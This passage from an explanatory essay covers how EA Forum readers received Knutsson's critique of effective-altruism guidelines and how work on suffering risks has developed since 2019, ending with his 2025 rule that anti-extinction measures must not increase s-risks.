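Knutsson's essay got a poor reception on the EA Forum, where someone else had posted a link to it. In the thread, *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford, who had questioned MIRI's prospects in 2013, called the essay "a trumped up and petty drama piece". Hurford found it very reasonable to have guidelines that keep people from trying to end the world. He also objected that Knutsson had published private correspondence and had not asked the people he accused for their side.

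Knutsson had explained that he did not ask for replies before publishing because doing so might have drawn attention to an essay that he feared could put him in danger, and because he lacked the time. Hurford thought neither reason was good enough. Not asking led to at least one error. Knutsson had misread a private message as an admission that someone else had written part of a book by MacAskill, and he apologised when the sender corrected him.

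Some readers were more sympathetic. One, an anonymous self-described academic, said that university teachers normally give a fair account of views they reject, so the syllabus was not standard practice. Another thought a better-researched essay a third as long could have been valuable. In *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, a fuller copy of the same thread, a reader partial to negative utilitarianism disliked Ord's 2013 essay but saw nothing dishonest in it.

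Most of the argument was about Ord's essay and Bostrom's CV, which Knutsson had also attacked while calling it a minor matter. Hardly anyone discussed the grant. Knutsson made it easy for readers to dismiss all his charges by presenting the most serious one alongside several trivial ones.

### Since 2019

Knutsson's essay, last updated in July 2022, still describes his questions as unanswered. The cooperation that EAF wanted has partly come about. Open Philanthropy is among the funders of the Center on Long-Term Risk (FRI's name since 2020). 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that once ignored s-risks, rated them a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, according to the EA Forum's *S-risk*. The label means that they might rank among the top global problems after further study. Most longtermist writing gives extinction a higher priority.

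Post titles in the EA Forum's *S-risk* list suggest that writers have become used to discussing s-risks and x-risks together. They include "S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures" from June 2024 and an April 2024 post on measuring malevolence to reduce both. In March 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk announced that year's summer research fellowship on the forum.

The argument for common ground has also developed. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, another essay on the forum, argues that people need not be especially suffering-focused to put a high value on preventing s-risks, because nearly all consequentialists and people who believe in duties or virtue want to prevent vast disasters with many very badly-off victims. This is close to what Open Philanthropy said it was paying for in 2019.

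Knutsson has continued to argue in journals for a stricter rule than common ground. JoA (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, introduced his 2025 article to the forum during a debate week on the future of humanity and placed it in an ethics of risk that does not assume any particular moral theory. The forum's other copy of the notice, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, quotes the article's conclusion that measures against extinction should be limited to those that also reduce, or at least do not increase, s-risks and personal disasters. Most people on both sides could accept this rule for work on AI alignment, if that work reduces suffering. But if Tomasik's forecast is right, simply raising the odds that humanity survives and settles space would break the rule, and the organisations that endorsed Beckstead's guidelines would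 have to give up some of the work they value most.
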